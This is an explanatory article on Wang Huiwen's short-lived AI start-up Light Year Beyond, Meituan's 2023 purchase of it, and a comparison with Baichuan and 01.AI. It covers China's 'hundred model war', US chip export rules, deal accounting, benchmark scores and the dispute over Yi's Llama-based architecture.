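# Wang Huiwen's Light Year Beyond and China's 2023 "hundred model war"

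## What was the "hundred model war", and what did Wang Huiwen set out to build?

In February 2023, Wang Huiwen, co-founder of the Chinese delivery company Meituan, set out to build "China's OpenAI" with his Beijing company Light Year Beyond (光年之外, Guangnian Zhiwai). OpenAI is the American laboratory behind the chatbot ChatGPT. Wang raised roughly US$280 million, but in June, four months after announcing the company, he resigned for health reasons and sold it to Meituan. Dozens of other Chinese companies were attempting something similar in the same months, a rush known in Chinese as 百模大战, or the "hundred model war". The models were large language models, neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to predict the next word and can then answer questions and write.

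### The rush after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 but did not offer it in mainland China or Hong Kong. Chinese users had found ways around the barrier by mid-January, as Gordon noted in *ChatGPT is a salvo in a growing generative A.I. 'arms race'* (2023), so there was visible demand in a market the strongest supplier did not serve. Chinese investors had already seen Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance succeed in a market without Facebook or YouTube, a precedent mentioned in a Bloomberg article that Stars and Stripes carried in June 2023.

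*Hundred Model War*, Colville's entry in the China Media Project's dictionary of Chinese political terms, dates one of the earliest printed uses of the phrase to March 2023. An unnamed entrepreneur told the podcast OneMoreAI that China had to have a big model of its own, and that competition would leave a few strong ones. The phrase reminds some Chinese readers of the Hundred Regiments Offensive (百团大战), a 1940 Communist campaign against the Japanese army. There was also a business precedent, the "Thousand Groupon War", a fight among Chinese group-buying sites that Meituan won with Wang Huiwen's help. State media used the new phrase approvingly, but Robin Li, chief executive of the search company Baidu, told a Shanghai conference in July 2024 that the war had wasted a great deal, "especially computing power".

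Estimates of the number of models vary by source and by what was counted. Zhang Yaqin, a former Baidu president who runs an AI institute at Tsinghua University, said in March 2023 that investors were seeking him out almost daily and that as many as 50 firms were working on large language models. By August the Internet Society of China had counted more than 80 models, China Daily reported, while a government research institute attributed 38 models to Beijing and 20 to Guangdong province. Colville, writing in mid-2024, gives a total of over 300, of which government statisticians had judged only about 100 substantial enough to compete with ChatGPT. Zhang counted firms while the others counted models, and one firm can release several, so the figures exaggerate how fast the number of real competitors grew. Many of the models also closely resembled each other, and Colville suspects that some companies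 built one mainly to be seen taking part.

The field was crowded and, by American standards, short of money. According to data from the consultancy Preqin, cited by Bloomberg, AI investment in the year to mid-June 2023 was US$4 billion in China and US$26.6 billion in the United States. Wang Huiwen eventually raised the equivalent of about 7 per cent of that Chinese total.

KrASIA's *China's Surge in AI Sees Large Language Models Take Center Stage* sorts the entrants into internet giants, older AI companies and start-ups. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei had data, engineers and existing products they could add a model to. The older AI companies were known for image or speech recognition. SenseTime announced its models in April 2023, and CloudWalk and iFlytek followed in May. Some start-ups came out of university laboratories, and others were founded by executives who had left large companies.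 Wang Xiaochuan, founder of the search engine Sogou, started Baichuan, and Kai-Fu Lee, former head of Google in China, started the company that became 01.AI. In May the quantitative hedge fund High-Flyer named its new model-building unit DeepSeek. Yu Lili's *The Madness of High-Flyer* (2023) described it as probably the most exotic competitor.

TechNode's *Who's who* (2023), a guide to the new founders published that March, listed Wang Huiwen first. Unlike him, the others on the list had led AI research or engineering: Wang Changhu at ByteDance, Zhou Bowen at the retailer JD.com, Li Yan at the video company Kuaishou, and Jia Yangqing at Alibaba. Zhou used his financing announcement to say that China's answer to ChatGPT "doesn't necessarily need an OpenAI imitator", which is what Wang Huiwen had promised to build.

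### What training a model takes

Training a model requires data, algorithms and compute (chips and the time to run them). In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage, the model predicts the next fragment of a text, and software adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model to make its later predictions slightly better. Engineers repeat this over an enormous body of text, using hundreds or thousands of graphics processors (GPUs), mostly made by the American company Nvidia.

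No single chip can hold a large model and process all that text in a reasonable time, so the work has to run on many chips at once. These chips must exchange partial results at every step, and if the links between them are slow, expensive chips sit idle. To divide the work well, engineers rely on a deep-learning framework, the software in which they write and run a neural network. Google's TensorFlow and Facebook's PyTorch are the best known.

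The links between chips also mattered because of US export controls. In August 2022 the US government told Nvidia to stop selling its A100 and H100 chips to customers in China, SiliconANGLE (2022) reported. General rules followed on 7 October. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) gave military modernisation, weapons development and surveillance as the reasons. The rules restricted chips partly based on link speed, so Nvidia made versions with slower links. The A800, which it began selling that November, moved data between chips at 400 gigabytes a second, compared with 600 for the A100. The H800 was an H100 with its link speed cut by about half, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800*. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent used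 the H800.

Washington closed that route a year later, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a new package on 17 October. The revised rule dropped the test of link speed and added one based on "performance density", roughly the processing power packed into a given area of chip; Hsiao (2023) gave 16 November as the date it would take effect. Officials said the new threshold would catch both the A800 and the H800, Export Compliance Daily reported. (The limits have moved again since. President Trump later approved sales of the H200, which the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* rates as far stronger than anything previously open to Chinese buyers.)

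Light Year Beyond was an independent company only during the period between the two rules. It could legally have bought A800s and H800s, so export law alone did not prevent it from training a large model. But Lan Zhenzhong, who founded a Hangzhou start-up, told Bloomberg that renting one A100 from a cloud service was very expensive, at 7 to 8 yuan an hour.

### Three posts in three days

Wang Huiwen, born in 1978, studied electronic engineering at Tsinghua, where he shared a room with Wang Xing. In 2005 the two founded Xiaonei, a Facebook-like network later renamed Renren, and in 2010 they founded Meituan, though according to one account Wang Huiwen joined Meituan only in 2011. At Meituan he ran food delivery, ride-hailing and bicycle sharing. He retired in December 2020, two years after the company listed in Hong Kong. Yu, in *Lightyears away*, reports that he disliked managing people and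 wanted more time with his family. A 2022 rich list put his fortune at about US$1.4 billion. In retirement he took an interest in blockchain technology. When he turned to AI, he changed the line on his social media profile from "learning crypto" to "learning artificial intelligence", according to TechNode's *Meituan co-founder aims to build Chinese version of OpenAI* (2023).

According to *Meituan Co-Founder Rushes to ChatGPT Trend, Investing USD 50 Million to Start* (Yang, 2023), Wang published an "Artificial Intelligence Manifesto" to his WeChat contacts on the evening of 11 February. He offered to join someone else's team, bringing US$50 million and asking for no particular salary or title. A day later he had ruled out existing companies and was inviting people to form a new one with him. On the morning of 13 February he announced that he would build China's OpenAI, named the company,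 and gave his terms.

Wang's US$50 million would buy 25 per cent of the company, valuing it at US$200 million. The other 75 per cent would go to the researchers he hoped to hire. He said investors had already subscribed US$230 million for the next round, and for now he was recruiting only research and development staff. He used an existing Beijing company, founded in 2018, with registered capital of 1 million yuan and himself as the only shareholder.

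These terms were generous to the researchers, who would together own three times as much as Wang, who was funding the company. The US$230 million had only been promised. Gao's *Former co-founder of Meituan enters the AI field*, citing the Chinese outlet Waves, reported on 14 February that no investor had signed a formal document and that the round's valuation was still undecided. Gao named the venture firms Source Code Capital and ZhenFund as the backers Wang had in mind.

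It is also unclear how carefully anyone had worked out the US$50 million. An unsigned article reposted online, *Meituan wholly acquires Lightyear Beyond* (2023), traces the figure to a dinner on 10 February at which Li Zhifei, founder of a voice-technology company, estimated US$20 million for compute, US$20 million for people and US$10 million for data. The article gives no source for the conversation, so the story is uncertain, but the split is at least plausible. At Lan's rental price, US$20 million would rent 5,000 A100s for about five months.

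Yu, in *Meituan CEO to invest in old friend's AI venture*, concluded that Wang's US$50 million was far from enough. Yu put the cost of training GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model from which ChatGPT's technology descends, at about US$4.6 million, and that of more sophisticated models at up to US$12 million. But US$50 million would pay for four training runs even at the higher figure. A stronger argument for Yu's conclusion is that such estimates usually cover only one successful run. A company also has to pay for failed runs, salaries and the chips needed to serve users, and then do it all again for the next model.

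"I do not understand AI technology currently, and I'm trying to learn," Wang wrote on the social network Jike. He planned to run the company and leave the research to people who could do it. Pan Helin, an economist at Zhejiang University, said in *Meituan Co-Founder Comes Out of Retirement to Set Up China's OpenAI* (Lu and Liu, 2023) that applications and a good reputation among users matter most in AI, and that the new company had yet to show it could achieve either.

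### Hiring, OneFlow and the first round

On 8 March, Meituan's chief executive, Wang Xing, said he would invest in Light Year Beyond's Series A, its first large round of outside money, and join its board, Dou reported in *Meituan CEO Joins Co-Founder's OpenAI-Like Startup* (2023). Wang Xing did not say how much he would invest. Later that month Wang Huiwen, who had stayed on Meituan's board after retiring, moved from an executive to a non-executive directorship, citing other business ventures and personal matters.

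Recruits joined the company in the same weeks. Pandaily's *Meituan Co-Founder's AI Startup to Acquire OneFlow Technology* names Liu Jiang, a vice-president of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, and Ma Zhankai, who had developed Sogou's software for typing Chinese. Wang also announced that he now had two co-founders, a specialist in infrastructure and a specialist in algorithms, but he did not name them.

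Light Year Beyond's largest addition was OneFlow, a Beijing company that made a deep-learning framework. At the end of March, Caixin's *Meituan Co-Founder's AI Startup to Buy OneFlow Technology* (2023) reported that Light Year Beyond would acquire it through an exchange of shares. Yuan Jinhui, a former senior researcher at Microsoft Research Asia, had founded OneFlow in 2017, and its framework competed with PyTorch, TensorFlow and Baidu's PaddlePaddle. The purchase was sensible for Wang, who could not write such software himself, because it brought in a working team that specialised in getting many chips to train one model. This skill was more valuable than usual because the chips on sale had deliberately slowed links. However, OneFlow had no large language model comparable to ChatGPT.

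Light Year Beyond ended up with less than half of OneFlow's equity, although the press called the deal an acquisition. According to Meituan's *Connected Transactions in Relation to the Acquisition of the Entire Interest* (2023), the stock exchange filing on the later sale, the deal was completed in April and Light Year Beyond held 46.52 per cent. Yuan held 34.63 per cent directly, and a partnership he almost wholly owned held another 18.84 per cent. The filing nevertheless counts OneFlow as part of the Light Year Beyond group. TMTPost's *Meituan Buys its Co-founder Wang Huiwen's AI Venture Light Year* (2023) cites an estimate that OneFlow was worth 500 million yuan, about US$70 million.

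Caixin's *Chinese Internet Giants, AI Startups Rush to Jump on ChatGPT Bandwagon* (2023) treated Wang's US$50 million and the OneFlow deal together as the signal that a Chinese AI gold rush was under way. In early April, while he was still hiring, Wang said in Caixin's *Meituan Co-Founder Scouts Talent for ChatGPT-Like Venture* (2023) that talent mattered more than capital for developing AI at that moment. By the end of June the company had about 70 employees.

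The Series A closed in May. Wang Xing's investment vehicle paid US$5 million for 0.43 per cent, and HongShan, the venture firm formerly called Sequoia China, paid US$28 million for 2.44 per cent. HongShan's price implies a valuation of about US$1.15 billion, more than five times the February figure, for a company that had not released a model. The ownership also differed greatly from the February offer. Wang Huiwen's holding company owned 76.72 per cent, outside investors owned the rest, and the filing lists no separate block for researchers. His holding company may still have held the shares meant for them. The filing also does not show his US$50 million as a payment for shares. It lists no acquisition cost for him, as founder, and does not show whether he put the money in some other way.

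### What the two Wangs said about AI

Wang Huiwen said very little on record about safety. He came closest in his recruitment appeal of 13 February, which sought people fanatical about AI changing the world and people who wanted to ensure that it benefits all of humanity. The second half closely follows OpenAI's mission statement, and he did not explain what it would require of his company. His other reported remarks from these months were about hiring, money and his conviction that he had to take part. Meituan's filing describes the company, in Meituan's words rather than Wang's, as dedicated to the "realization and universal access" of artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most intellectual work that people can do. That phrase covers the company's ambition and the distribution of AGI, but not safety.

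Wang Xing said slightly more. In his March post, he wrote that large models excited him because of the productivity they would create and worried him because of their future impact on the whole world, as translated by Li (2023) in *Meituan Settles Biggest AIGC Deal in China*. Yu's version also has him "both excited and worried". Jiang's paraphrase in *Meituan CEO Wang Xing breaks social media silence* is milder and has him "curious" about the impact. Worry is the likelier reading because two translations agree on it, but he did not say what impact he feared. He wrote that he was investing anyway because he and Wang Huiwen had been building companies together for nearly twenty years and his friend had made up his mind. On 25 May, presenting Meituan's quarterly results, Wang Xing called AI a greater opportunity than the iPhone or the internet. He added that Meituan was developing its own large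 model but had nothing to show yet.

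## Why did Meituan buy the company after four months, and what became of it?

A month after Wang Xing told investors that Meituan had no model to show yet, Wang Huiwen left Meituan's board. According to Meituan's *Resignation of a Non-Executive Director and an Authorized Representative* (2023), published on 25 June, he was resigning effective 26 June "due to personal health reasons" and had no disagreement with the company. Meituan seems not to have expected this even in early June. On 8 June it had sent shareholders the papers for its annual meeting, which included a vote on re-electing him. It had to withdraw that item five days before the meeting.

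The announcement covered his posts at Meituan but did not mention Light Year Beyond. Li, citing the Chinese technology outlet GeekPark, reports that Wang told his team and investors he would have to step down, and that he contacted Tencent, ByteDance, Kuaishou and Meituan about possible solutions. This single second-hand account gives no terms, so it is unclear whether Tencent, ByteDance or Kuaishou made an offer. AVCJ's *Meituan to buy China AGI player Light Year*, citing local media, lists Tencent among the Series A investors, so it already had a reason to be interested.

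Meituan signed the purchase on 29 June, four days after announcing Wang's resignation. That is fast for a deal of about US$284 million, but almost everything Light Year Beyond owned was cash, which is easy to value.

### Working through the price

Light Year Beyond was legally two companies, so Meituan signed two contracts, each conditional on the other. One, registered in the Cayman Islands, had sold shares to outside investors for US dollars. The other was Wang's Beijing company, whose main asset was the OneFlow stake. It had borrowed yuan by issuing convertible bonds, which lenders can later exchange for shares.

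The payments below come from Meituan's *Connected Transactions* (2023), the stock exchange filing on the sale.

| Who | Holding | Cost of the holding | Received in the sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang Huiwen's holding company | 76.72% of the Cayman company | None recorded | Nothing |
| HongShan | 2.44% of the Cayman company | US$28,000,000 | US$28,000,000 |
| Wang Xing's investment vehicle | 0.43% of the Cayman company | US$5,000,000 | US$5,000,000 |
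| Other shareholders | 20.41% of the Cayman company | Not disclosed | US$200,673,600 |
| Bondholders | Convertible bonds of the Beijing company | 366,924,000 yuan | 366,924,000 yuan |
| Wang Huiwen | 100% of the Beijing company | Not disclosed | 1 yuan |

The four shareholder payments add up to US$233,673,600. Meituan also agreed to put enough money into the Beijing company for it to repay its bonds in full. AVCJ converts that debt to US$50.6 million, which makes the total US$284.3 million. Meituan put Light Year Beyond's net cash on the same day at US$285,035,563 and said that the parties had set the price with reference to it. The two figures differ by less than US$1 million, so Meituan was paying about the value of the company's net cash and roughly nothing for the team and its software.

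The term "net cash" is misleading here because the US$285 million is the company's cash before subtracting the bonds. Net cash normally means cash minus debts, and if the figure had been calculated that way, Meituan would have come out about US$50 million ahead. The sale closed in August, and the note on it in Meituan's *2023 Interim Report* (2023) starts from cash of about US$286 million, subtracts the bonds, and arrives at net assets of 1,675 million yuan, or about US$234 million, which is what Meituan paid the shareholders.

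A more exact figure for the deal's net cash cost, calculated from the cash-flow statement in Meituan's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), is 1.8 million yuan, or about US$250,000. Light Year Beyond's bank balance was 365.1 million yuan more than Meituan paid the shareholders, and Meituan then spent 366.9 million yuan repaying the bonds. Meituan also recorded no new goodwill that year. Goodwill is the amount a buyer pays above the value of the assets it can identify.

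Finet (2023), a Hong Kong financial outlet, reached much the same conclusion within days of the announcement. It noted that Meituan could take over the company at no net cost, although it might have to put money in before it could withdraw the company's cash. Other coverage emphasized the gross figure. TMTPost put a price of 2.065 billion yuan in its headline, and Li called the purchase China's biggest deal in AI-generated content. TechNode's *Meituan purchases co-founder's AI firm Light Year* (2023) came closer to Finet's view by describing the dollar payment as a refund to investors.

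Li also called the deal a bailout, although Light Year Beyond had plenty of money. Its problem was the loss of its leader. The investors could probably have recovered most of their money by closing the company, but Meituan repaid them quickly and in full, and gave the staff an employer.

### What the investors and Wang gave up

AVCJ concluded that the existing investors would get back what they had put in. The filing confirms this to the dollar for HongShan and Wang Xing, but it is an inference for the other shareholders because Meituan did not disclose what they had paid.

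If the US$234 million had been split by shareholding, the outside shareholders, who owned 23.28 per cent of the Cayman company, would have received about US$54 million and Wang about US$179 million. Instead, the outside shareholders received all of it, probably because the Series A investors held preferred shares, which usually entitle investors to their money back before the founder receives anything. But the filing does not give the terms of those shares, and Wang may have agreed to take nothing.

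On paper his stake had been worth far more than that, about US$880 million at the US$1.15 billion valuation implied by HongShan's price in May. That valuation is calculated from the issued shares; neither Meituan nor HongShan published one. It excludes warrants, which are rights to buy further shares. The Cayman company had issued some in May, and their holders surrendered them in the sale for no stated payment.

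The warrant holders may well have been the same investors as the bondholders, though Meituan describes both groups only as independent third parties. If so, they would have lent yuan to the Beijing company and received a right to shares in the Cayman company, and they would have had no further claim once Meituan repaid the loan. If the two groups were the same and the warrants covered shares worth as much as the bonds, the valuation rises to about US$1.2 billion.

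The other shareholders seem to have got a better price than HongShan. Their US$200.7 million for 20.41 per cent implies a valuation of about US$980 million, and the same shares would have cost about US$234 million at HongShan's price. Some of these shareholders may have invested earlier on cheaper terms, or held shares they had not paid for.

Any of these valuations was high for a company with no model. Finet compared Light Year Beyond with MiniMax, a start-up that had already built its own models for text, speech and images. In June, MiniMax was reported to be raising US$250 million, including US$40 million from Tencent, at a valuation of US$1.2 billion. Investors had valued Light Year Beyond at about the same level when it had a founder, a plan and a minority stake in OneFlow.

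### Two puzzles in the accounts

Wang's February split would have given him 25 per cent of the company and the researchers 75 per cent. After outside investors took 23.28 per cent, that would have left him with about 19 per cent and the researchers with about 58 per cent. But a company he wholly owned held the remaining 76.72 per cent. Meituan calls its list of shareholders "simplified", so that block may have included the researchers' shares. Wang may equally have changed the terms. Either way, nobody's payout was affected, because the whole block sold for nothing.

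The Cayman company had an unaudited book value of US$283.6 million, and its outside shareholders received US$233.7 million, apparently the sum they had invested. The difference of US$49.9 million is almost exactly the US$50 million Wang had promised to contribute, but the filing records no cost for his shares.

The later accounts make it less likely that a separate US$50 million from Wang was still in the company. The shareholders' and bondholders' money totaled US$284.3 million, and Light Year Beyond held about US$286 million when the sale closed. With Wang's money added, it should have held more than US$330 million, unless it had spent about US$50 million in its few months of existence.

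The book values do not match the cash either. Excluding OneFlow, the Beijing company had a book value of 348 million yuan, or about US$48 million. Added to the Cayman company's figure, that makes more than US$330 million, but the group reported only US$285 million in cash. Part of the total was therefore either not cash or counted twice. Finet suggested that the Beijing figure might consist mainly of cash or cash commitments from investors. The Cayman figure could also include commitments, and an unpaid one from Wang would explain the gap. An entry for the warrants would explain it about as well. Both questions remain open because the notes on the purchase in Meituan's interim and annual reports give only totals.

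### The board vote

The sale used Meituan's money to repay two of its directors, so it fell under Hong Kong's rules on connected transactions. These rules cover deals between a listed company and people close enough to influence it. Wang Xing owned the vehicle that received US$5 million. Neil Shen, a non-executive director, controlled the HongShan fund that received US$28 million. Wang Huiwen had resigned three days before the signing, but he also counted as connected because the rules cover anyone who has been a director in the previous twelve months.

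The exchange's requirements for a deal with connected parties depend on the deal's size relative to the listed company. The part of this deal that involved connected sellers came to between 0.1 and 5 per cent on the highest of the applicable size tests, so Meituan had to announce and report the deal but did not need independent shareholders to vote on it.

Wang Xing and Shen abstained from the board vote. The remaining directors, Mu Rongjun, an executive director, and the three independent directors, Gordon Orr, Leng Xuesong and Harry Shum, judged the terms fair and reasonable. Wang Xing and Shen had a conflict of interest, but it cost Meituan's other shareholders little. Neither man made a profit, and the cash Meituan acquired covered what it paid them. The other shareholders' main expense was the future cost of employing the team, which was not part of the price.

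### What Meituan obtained

Meituan said it bought the company to acquire technology and talent that would make it more competitive in AI. It took on about 70 staff and, according to TMTPost, said it would support their continued work on large models. There is no record that Light Year Beyond had released one. The only technical experience Meituan singled out in the filing was developing a deep-learning framework, which was OneFlow's business.

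OneFlow's finances were weak. It lost 22.7 million yuan in 2021 and 19.2 million in 2022, and at the end of 2022 its assets exceeded its debts by only 566,832 yuan, or about US$80,000. The press estimated its value at 500 million yuan, almost 900 times as much. The estimate could still be right, because most of a young software company's value is in its engineers and code, which hardly show up on a balance sheet. But at its 2022 loss rate of 1.6 million yuan a month, OneFlow would have needed new money very soon if Light Year Beyond had not bought in.

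Meituan got only part of OneFlow, because Yuan Jinhui did not sell his stake of about 52 per cent. Meituan said Light Year Beyond controlled OneFlow but did not explain how a minority stake gave it control.

That may have changed by the end of the year. In its *2023 Annual Report*, Meituan recorded 30.4 million yuan of new stakes in associates (companies it can influence but does not control) as coming from a business combination. Light Year Beyond is the only such combination it describes for 2023, so the 30.4 million yuan could be a stake in OneFlow, though Meituan does not name the company.

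The purchase was a small matter for Meituan, which spent 5.4 billion yuan on research and development in the second quarter of 2023 alone and could easily absorb the salaries of 70 more people. In his letter to shareholders of 24 August, published in the *2023 Interim Report*, Wang Xing gave autonomous delivery as his example of technical progress and mentioned neither Light Year Beyond nor large language models. The purchase makes sense mainly because it was cheap. Meituan was behind in AI and could hire a ready-made team for almost nothing, and Wang Xing could help a friend he had backed with his own money.

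### Where the people went

Yuan Jinhui went on to found SiliconFlow, which runs AI models on its servers for customers who build them into their own products. This work uses much of the same expertise as OneFlow's framework, since both depend on running neural networks efficiently on chips, but it does not require paying to train a large model.

Wang Huiwen returned to Meituan within a year. In April 2024, Wang Xing told staff that his co-founder would be a part-time consultant, advising on "strategy, technology innovation, and new business exploration", according to TechNode's *Light Year founder Wang Huiwen returns to Meituan as part-time consultant* (2024). He later led GN06, one of Meituan's AI teams.

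He also invested in other founders' companies. His family office, which manages his private wealth, has held stakes in Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, and Butterfly Effect, the company behind the AI agent Manus. The Butterfly Effect stake might have paid off when Meta tried to buy Manus for US$2 billion, but China blocked the purchase, Fortune (2026) reported in April. In February 2026, three years after he appealed for people to build China's OpenAI, Wang put out a call for start-ups working with OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent.

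Meituan later released its own large language models under the name LongCat, but there is no documented link between LongCat and the staff who came with Light Year Beyond. Meituan also had an in-house model project, which Wang Xing had mentioned before the sale. According to Finet's summary of his remarks, he acknowledged that Meituan was still catching up. The company added 4.7 billion yuan of computer equipment in 2023, more than twice Light Year Beyond's cash, although Meituan's accounts do not separate AI equipment from the rest. Some of the 70 may have worked on LongCat, but Meituan had the people and the money to build it without them.

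## How did Baichuan and 01.AI compare, and where did they end up?

Wang Xiaochuan and Kai-Fu Lee are the closest comparisons to Wang Huiwen. Both were well known in Chinese technology before 2023, began building a model company within about two months of his announcement, and could raise money on their reputations. Unlike him, they stayed in charge and released models.

### Baichuan's first models

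Wang Xiaochuan founded Sogou in 2004 to compete with Baidu. Sogou attracted users with its software for typing Chinese characters, then directed them to its search engine. The company went public in 2017, and Tencent later bought it in a deal worth US$3.5 billion. TMTPost's *Baichuan's Last Co-founder Leaves*, a critical history published in July 2026, notes that Wang also backed ventures in traditional Chinese medicine and AI dentistry.

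He announced Baichuan on 10 April 2023. According to headlines collected in DoNews' *Baichuan Intelligence*, he was building "a Chinese version of OpenAI" and expected to release China's best large model within the year. He had US$50 million of seed money, the same sum Wang Huiwen had offered in February, and he persuaded many of his former Sogou subordinates to join him, Stars and Stripes reported. On 15 June, 66 days after the announcement, Baichuan released an open model, which anyone can download. Light Year Beyond was independent for 136 days, and there is no record of it releasing a model.

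Wang Xiaochuan told Bloomberg that month that China was three years behind the United States but might catch up in less time. He said Baichuan had made do with A800 chips and would receive the more capable H800s in June.

Baichuan released its second generation of models in September. *Baichuan 2* (Yang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) describes two models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company trained both on a cluster of 1,024 A800s, using 2.6 trillion tokens (fragments of words), about twice as much text as it had used for its first models.

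Mistakes at this scale are expensive, so it helps to know in advance roughly how good a model will be. The team first trained small models, of 10 million to 3 billion parameters, and fitted a curve to their results:

$$L = aC^b + L_\infty$$

Here *L* is the model's prediction error and *C* is the computation used for training. The constants *a* and *b* come from the small models, and *L*∞ is the error that no amount of computation removes. The curve closely predicted the errors of both final models.

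The final training run was probably cheap. By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six calculations per parameter per token, or about 2 × 10²³ in total for the larger model. At the speed Yang and colleagues report, their cluster would have needed about 13 days. Renting that many chips at the 7 to 8 yuan an hour that Lan Zhenzhong quoted for an A100 would have cost roughly US$330,000. This leaves out salaries, data and failed experiments, but a founder with US$50 million could afford a model of this size.

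### 01.AI and Yi-34B

Kai-Fu Lee knew the technology better than either Wang. He wrote his doctoral dissertation on speech recognition at Carnegie Mellon in the 1980s, according to Vice's *China-U.S. AI Arms Race Heats Up*. He then worked at Apple, founded Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing and ran Google's Chinese business until 2009. After that, his venture firm, Sinovation Ventures, became known for backing companies such as the photo-app maker Meitu.

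Lee began assembling a team in March 2023 and 01.AI started operating in June, The Edge Singapore reported. Its first large model, Yi-34B, came out in early November. By then a funding round that included Alibaba's cloud unit had valued the company at more than US$1 billion. The press said it reached that valuation within eight months, which is right if counted from the first hires in March. Lee wrote on LinkedIn that China was behind in language models but that Yi could compete globally, according to The Decoder. Knight (2024), in *This Chinese Startup Is Winning the Open Source AI Race*, reports that Lee called Yi-34B the culmination of his life's work and wanted to build some of the first "killer apps" on language models.

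01.AI's technical report, *Yi* (2024), covers models with 6 billion and 34 billion parameters, trained on 3.1 trillion tokens of English and Chinese. The team chose 34 billion so that a compressed version would run on a single consumer graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory. To teach the model to hold a conversation, 01.AI's engineers used fewer than 10,000 dialogues and checked every one themselves, whereas Baichuan had used more than 100,000 examples.

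Both companies also published scores for OpenAI's models, which allows a rough comparison. MMLU consists of multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects, and C-Eval is a similar test in Chinese. GSM8K tests school mathematics and HumanEval tests programming. The scores are percentages and date from 2023 and early 2024.

| Test | Baichuan 2, 13 billion | GPT-3.5 / GPT-4, as given by Baichuan | Yi-34B | GPT-3.5 / GPT-4, as given by 01.AI |
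|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 59.2 | 68.5 / 83.9 | 76.3 | 69.1 / 83.0 |
| C-Eval | 58.1 | 51.1 / 68.4 | 81.4 | 52.5 / 69.9 |
| GSM8K | 52.8 | 57.8 / 90.0 | 67.2 | 57.1 / 92.0 |
| HumanEval | 17.1 | 52.4 / 69.5 | 23.2 | 48.1 / 67.0 |

Yi-34B was clearly the stronger model, but it was also much larger and, by the same rule of thumb, took about three times as much computation to train. Both models beat GPT-3.5 on the Chinese questions, and Yi-34B also beat GPT-4 on them. Both were poor at programming, and 01.AI's researchers had deliberately limited the code and mathematics in their training text. Yi-34B did less well on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between answers from two models, than on the exams. In December 2023 its chat version was rated 1110, just below GPT-3.5 at 1117 and well below GPT-4 Turbo at 1243.

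The scores companies report for their rivals deserve more suspicion. The *Yi* report gives Baichuan's 13-billion-parameter model only 22.1 on GSM8K. That is less than half the score Baichuan reported, and lower than the 24.5 the *Yi* report gives Baichuan's smaller model. 01.AI's researchers noted that differences in prompts and scoring can change results, but a gap this large may be an error.

### The dispute over Llama

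Yi-34B had the same architecture as Llama, Meta's family of open models. An architecture is the layout of a neural network and doesn't include its parameters, so two models with the same architecture can still differ greatly in what they have learned.

In November 2023, the developer ehartford pointed out on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that Yi matched Llama except for the names of two components. ehartford thanked 01.AI for an excellent model and asked it to use Llama's names so that software written for Llama would work with Yi. Chinese media saw the renaming as an attempt to hide where the design came from.

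01.AI handled the first day badly. It told Chinese outlets that Yi followed the proven structure of GPT, according to TechNode's *Kai-Fu Lee's AI large language model Yi used Meta's Llama architecture* (2023), which was true of almost every language model and did not answer the complaint. Richard Lin, the Yi team's open-source director, then apologised on Hugging Face. Lin wrote that the team had renamed parts of the code for its experiments, had forgotten to change them back, and would now adopt the Llama names. The company denied that it had meant to hide the source, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese tech unicorn 01.AI admits 'oversight' in changing name of AI model*.

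Some developers also thought that Llama's licence covered its code as well as its parameters. If so, using the code could make Yi a derivative of Llama and subject to Meta's terms. A developer who had helped adapt Llama for Hugging Face's software replied that the licence did not cover the adapted code.

The New York Times reopened the matter in February 2024 by reporting that 01.AI had built on Meta's technology. EleutherAI, a research group that has released its own language models, called this a misreading. It traced the main features of Llama 2's architecture to earlier published work, much of it from Google and one part from the Chinese company Zhuiyi Technology. Meta had not published its training data or training software, so 01.AI had to create its own.

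EleutherAI's argument is convincing on the main question, because preparing data and running the training were the difficult and expensive parts. But the complaint about credit was fair. An entrepreneur in Hangzhou told the South China Morning Post that acknowledging an architecture is like citing a research paper. 01.AI later thanked the Llama community in its model card, *Yi 34B*, but insisted that its models "are NOT derivatives of Llama".

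### The three ventures side by side

| | Light Year Beyond | Baichuan | 01.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founder's background | Wang Huiwen: co-founder of Meituan, ran delivery and transport | Wang Xiaochuan: founder of Sogou | Kai-Fu Lee: speech researcher, executive, investor |
| Start | February 2023 | April 2023 | Hiring from March 2023, operating from June |
| Money raised | About US$284 million | US$50 million seed, then 5 billion yuan (about US$690 million) by July 2024 | US$250 million round, not yet complete in May 2024 |
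| Source of the team | OneFlow and individual recruits | Many former Sogou staff | Lee's own recruits |
| Chips | Not disclosed | A800, then H800 | H100 and H800 |
| First model | None on record | June 2023, after two months | November 2023, after five months of operation |
| Late 2026 | Part of Meituan | Independent, builds medical models | Independent, adapts other companies' models for businesses |

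Baichuan's total funding is uncertain. Alibaba, Tencent and Xiaomi took part in a US$300 million "A1" round in October 2023, and the name suggests it was the first part of the 5 billion yuan Series A. If it was separate, Baichuan raised just over US$1 billion.

01.AI had the best chips of the three. Rai (2024) reports in *China is still waiting for its 'ChatGPT moment'* that Alibaba supplied it with H100s, and quotes Lee as saying they had entered China legally. Washington had told Nvidia to stop selling H100s to Chinese customers before 01.AI existed, so a large investor with its own supply was a considerable advantage.

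None of the three founders is still trying to build a leading general model. Wang Huiwen's later team at Meituan worked on companion apps and chatbots, separately from the company's model developers, according to KrASIA's *Meituan co-founder returns to lead company's AI ambitions*. Lee and Wang Xiaochuan both changed course in early 2025.

### 01.AI gives up pre-training

Lee had worried about costs for some time. In March 2024 he predicted a "reckoning" for AI companies that failed to make a profit, according to *Leading China VC Kai-Fu Lee warns an investor reckoning is coming* (Hetzner, 2024). Two months later he released Yi-Large, a bigger model available only as a paid service, and Wanzhi, an office assistant. He told Rai that 01.AI would be "steps behind" when GPT-5 arrived and that he preferred affordable models to giant ones. The company was still developing its own models that December,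 when it published its *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024).

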